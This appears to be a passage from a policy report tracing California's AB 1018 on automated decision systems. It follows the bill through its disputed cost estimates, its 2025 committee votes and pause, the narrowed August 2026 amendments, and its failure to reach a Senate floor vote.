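The cost estimate for state agencies conflicted with the state's own records. A 2023 law required the Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies used. Nearly 200 agencies reported that they had none, according to LAist's *Three bills would protect California workers from AI management*, although some were using or had used such systems. If the agencies' reports were accurate, complying with AB 1018 should have cost them little, so either the estimate was too high or the inventory had missed many systems.

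Part of the explanation may be that agencies disagreed about what counted as an automated decision system. The corrections department told the Appropriations Committee that it used none, but the committee listed several tools the department used to assess prisoners' needs or their risk of reoffending. If the bill covered those tools, the cost could be significant. AB 1018 also covered some decisions that the inventory law did not mention, such as those about utilities and elections. The inventory has no information about counties, and it gives no reason to doubt the courts' estimate, since the Judicial Council named tools it was using.

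Bauer-Kahan said in late August that the cost estimates surprised her, given the reports that state agencies made little use of these systems. She said she was trying to understand the figures and had no plans to amend the bill, but would lower costs where it made sense. The amendments that excluded generative AI came less than two weeks later. They may have removed at least one expense, because the Department of Finance had warned that AB 1018 could apply to its trial of generative AI for analyzing bills.

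## Why did the bill stall in 2025 and fail in 2026?

AB 1018 passed every vote held on it, but the full Senate never voted on it. Bauer-Kahan paused the bill in September 2025, saying she wanted more talks with the governor's office and other interested parties. A much weaker version returned in August 2026, but the session ended before the Senate voted on it. The official records contain no reason for the lack of a vote.

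### The votes in 2025

The bill's legislative history records six votes:

| Date | Body | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 22 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 9 | 3 |
| April 29 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 8 | 3 |
| May 23 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 10 | 3 |
| June 2 | Full Assembly | 50 | 16 |
| July 15 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 11 | 2 |
| August 29 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 2 |

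The bill received 50 votes in the Assembly, nine more than the 41 it needed. Thirteen members did not vote, which had the same effect as voting no. Both appropriations committees put the bill on the suspense file, where AB 331 had died in 2023, and both later released it.

AB 1018 needed 21 votes in the Senate. Fourteen senators had voted for it in the two committees, and another, Steve Padilla, was a coauthor. If all 15 had stayed with the bill, it would have needed six more votes. This count is only a rough guide, because a senator can support a bill in committee and oppose it on the floor.

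### The pause

Bauer-Kahan announced the pause on Friday, September 12. The next day, the last of the 2025 session, Senator Scott Wiener asked to move the bill to the inactive file. He had voted for it in July and Bauer-Kahan had already announced the pause, so his request does not suggest that he opposed the bill.

AB 1018 therefore became a two-year bill, which the Legislature could take up again in the second year of its two-year session. Several other bills also became two-year bills, according to Alajaji (2026) in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, a review of the session for the Electronic Frontier Foundation. AB 1018 stayed on the Senate floor and did not have to go through the committees again, although the Assembly would still have had to approve the Senate's amendments. AB 2930 could not be carried over in 2024 because it reached the inactive file at the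 end of a session's second year.

In her office's *1018 Legislative Update*, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan explained that she wanted time for "additional stakeholder engagement" and "productive conversations with the Governor's office". She said she was not retreating and the bill had strong support in both houses. The announcement also quoted TechEquity and a board member of SEIU 1021, a local union, but not the Federation.

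Others put more weight on lobbying. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity told CalMatters she had seen more lobbyists trying to kill AB 1018 that week than any other AI bill. She still thought it could have passed, and said the pause was meant to allow time to work with the governor. As a sponsor, she had an interest in making the bill look viable, and she gave no vote count. Raji, the Berkeley researcher, saw corporate influence in the delay, similar to what she had experienced while helping with a report on AI policy for California.

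The bill faced heavy opposition. The technology trade group TechNet ran video advertisements against it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that it would impose costs far outside California, and a coalition that included hospitals, Kaiser Permanente and the software company Epic Systems urged lawmakers to vote no. This opposition does not show that the bill lacked the votes, and neither Bauer-Kahan nor Gordon said that it did or that Newsom had threatened a veto.

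Newsom vetoed SB 7 a month later, and his reasons suggest that he might have objected to AB 1018's notices too, but what his office told Bauer-Kahan is not on record.

### The narrower bill of August 2026

The bill came off the inactive file on August 21, 2026, ten days before the deadline. The Senate amended it that day and again on August 28.

The biggest loss was testing. The bill no longer required developers to assess a system's accuracy or look for disparate impacts, and it dropped both the outside audits planned for 2030 and the ban on advertising performance that an assessment did not support. Developers only had to give deployers instructions, explain whether deployers could fine-tune the system (adjust it with more data), and supply the technical information deployers needed to comply. When Bauer-Kahan paused the bill, Gordon had summed up its protections as testing tools for bias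 and telling people when AI plays a role in critical decisions, but only the second remained.

The main new idea was the "adverse outcome". Previously, deployers owed everyone an individual notice after a decision, along with a chance to correct data and appeal. In the August text they owed these only to people for whom the decision went badly. GovBuddy reproduces the definition, which has two parts:

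- The decision denies, ends or materially reduces someone's access to, selection for or pay for an opportunity or service.
- The decision gives someone materially worse terms than similar people get, and those terms are reasonably likely to limit, delay, effectively deny or fundamentally alter access.

A rejected tenant would meet the first part. A tenant who was accepted but charged a larger deposit than similar tenants would have to meet the second, and the landlord could argue that the deposit had not limited her access to the apartment. The new trigger would have saved a lot of work for a lender that approves most applications, but much less for an employer with hundreds of applicants for each job, because the employer rejects nearly all of them.

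Deployers also got 30 days to send the notice instead of five. The change would make compliance easier, but an applicant who hoped to appeal might not receive the notice until someone else had started the job.

The list of covered decisions shrank from sixteen areas to seven: employment, education, housing, health care, financial services, insurance, and government benefits or services. Criminal justice, utilities, elections and legal services were among the areas removed. Removing criminal justice should have answered the Judicial Council's fear of losing its pretrial tools.

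The bill still covered health care, but with large exemptions. Organizations covered by HIPAA (the federal health privacy law) and their contractors were mostly exempt. According to the August 28 text, they still had to give a general notice before a decision. The full rules applied to them only for employment decisions and for decisions about a patient's eligibility for financial assistance. The bill also exempted medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees.

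These exemptions undercut the coalition's best example, the system that underestimated how sick Black patients were. A hospital using such a system would apparently have owed patients only a general notice, and the developer would not have had to test it.

The amendments of August 28 gave the California Chamber of Commerce several things it had asked for in 2025. They made the Attorney General the bill's only enforcer, but did not change the maximum penalty. Until 2030, before suing over a violation he thought could be fixed, he would have had to give the company 60 days to fix it. He could have skipped this step if the company had broken the law knowingly, or if a developer had already received a notice of violation. The rights to correction and appeal would have applied only to deployers with more than 25 employees, a smaller concession than the exemption the Chamber had wanted.

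### What a rejected applicant would have had

In the earlier example, résumé software credited an applicant with three years of experience instead of eight. Under the August 28 text, she could not have opted out, and the employer could have told her about the software through a general notice on its website. The notice had to explain how to find out what types of personal characteristics the system assessed and where they came from.

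Her rejection would have been an adverse outcome, so the employer would normally have had 30 days to send her a description of the decision and the software's role in it. The August 21 version required the notice to include the personal characteristics the system assessed, the sources of her information and the factors that most affected the result. A week later, the Senate amended the bill so that she would have to ask for those details, and the employer would have 30 business days to reply.

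She had 30 business days, about six weeks, to request a correction and appeal, but the text was unclear about when this period began. If it began with the decision, she could have had less than two weeks left when the notice arrived. If it began with the notice, the employer could still have used the entire period to answer her questions. In either case, she might have had to appeal before learning that the software had her experience wrong.

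She might not have received the notice at all. The text made an exception for software that sorts résumés "based on bona fide occupational qualifications" but did not define the phrase. In discrimination law, it refers to a narrow defense for jobs that require, for example, a person of a particular sex. In a clause about sorting résumés, it could also mean ordinary job requirements, and an employer could argue that these include years of experience.

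The exception covered only the notice, so she would have kept her rights to correct the record and appeal if the employer had more than 25 employees, but the employer might not have had to tell her about them. The August 28 amendments also removed those rights from the information deployers had to offer before a decision. She would have had to know the law already or ask, using the contact details in the general notice.

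Under the amended AB 1018, a worker whose employer ignored the rules could have complained only to the Attorney General, since the Labor Commissioner and the Civil Rights Department could no longer enforce the bill. Her rights under existing discrimination law would not have changed. But if the software scored women lower, the bill would not have required anyone to find out, and she would have lacked the test results that the original version was meant to produce.

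The bill's exclusion for generative AI did not apply to systems intended or advertised for profiling people to make consequential decisions. The bill therefore covered a chatbot sold for screening applicants, though it might not have covered a general-purpose one.

### Supporters and opponents after the cuts

The Orange County Business Council, a business association, called the August 21 changes meaningful improvements but still opposed the bill. In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), the council argued that California businesses already had to follow many state and federal rules on privacy, employment and consumer protection, and that AB 1018 would add another set, along with the risk of lawsuits. It expected this to discourage companies, especially small and midsize ones, from adopting AI. It also feared that California's rules would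 conflict with those of other states and the federal government.

Most of this is an argument against any state law on the subject, so further cuts would probably not have satisfied the council. Its concern about small firms was more specific. It published its position on August 24, four days before the Senate limited the appeals requirement to larger deployers and added the 60-day period for fixing violations.

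The Office of Senate Floor Analyses still listed the Federation as a supporter in its analysis of August 24, 2026. The office reported verifying the list on August 22, the day after the first round of cuts. This is weak evidence that the Federation backed the narrower bill, because the supporters and opponents are the same as in the September 2025 analysis and the office may have carried the lists over. The arguments were certainly out of date, since the analysis still quoted the coalition's praise for testing and the credit unions' objection to the opt-out, although the bill no longer contained either. It also repeated cost estimates from 2025 that included audits.

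### The final days

On August 30, the Senate ordered the bill to third reading, the stage at which it can hold a final vote. The bill's history lists no later action. One day remained in the session, and the Assembly would also have had to approve the Senate's amendments.

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) for August 31 and September 1 lists actions on Assembly bills in both chambers. It skips from AB 982 to AB 1099, so it records no vote or other action on AB 1018. There is also no record of a request to move the bill back to the inactive file, as Wiener had done a year earlier. The bill was apparently still awaiting a vote when time ran out. The California Hospital Association lists it as dead.

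That day, the Senate passed AB 1331, the Federation's bill on workplace surveillance, by 28 to 5. SB 947 also cleared its last vote, by 28 to 10, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026). The Senate passed another of Bauer-Kahan's bills, on technology to stop 3D printers from making guns, by 29 to 10. Senators were therefore willing to regulate AI at work and to pass a contested bill by the same author, but this does not explain why they never voted on AB 1018.

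Neither the official records nor the hospital association's tracker gives a reason. The bill may have lacked votes, Bauer-Kahan may have decided not to proceed with the weakened text, or there may have been another cause. Since 2026 was the second year of the session, she could not pause the bill again. Another attempt would require a new bill in the next session.
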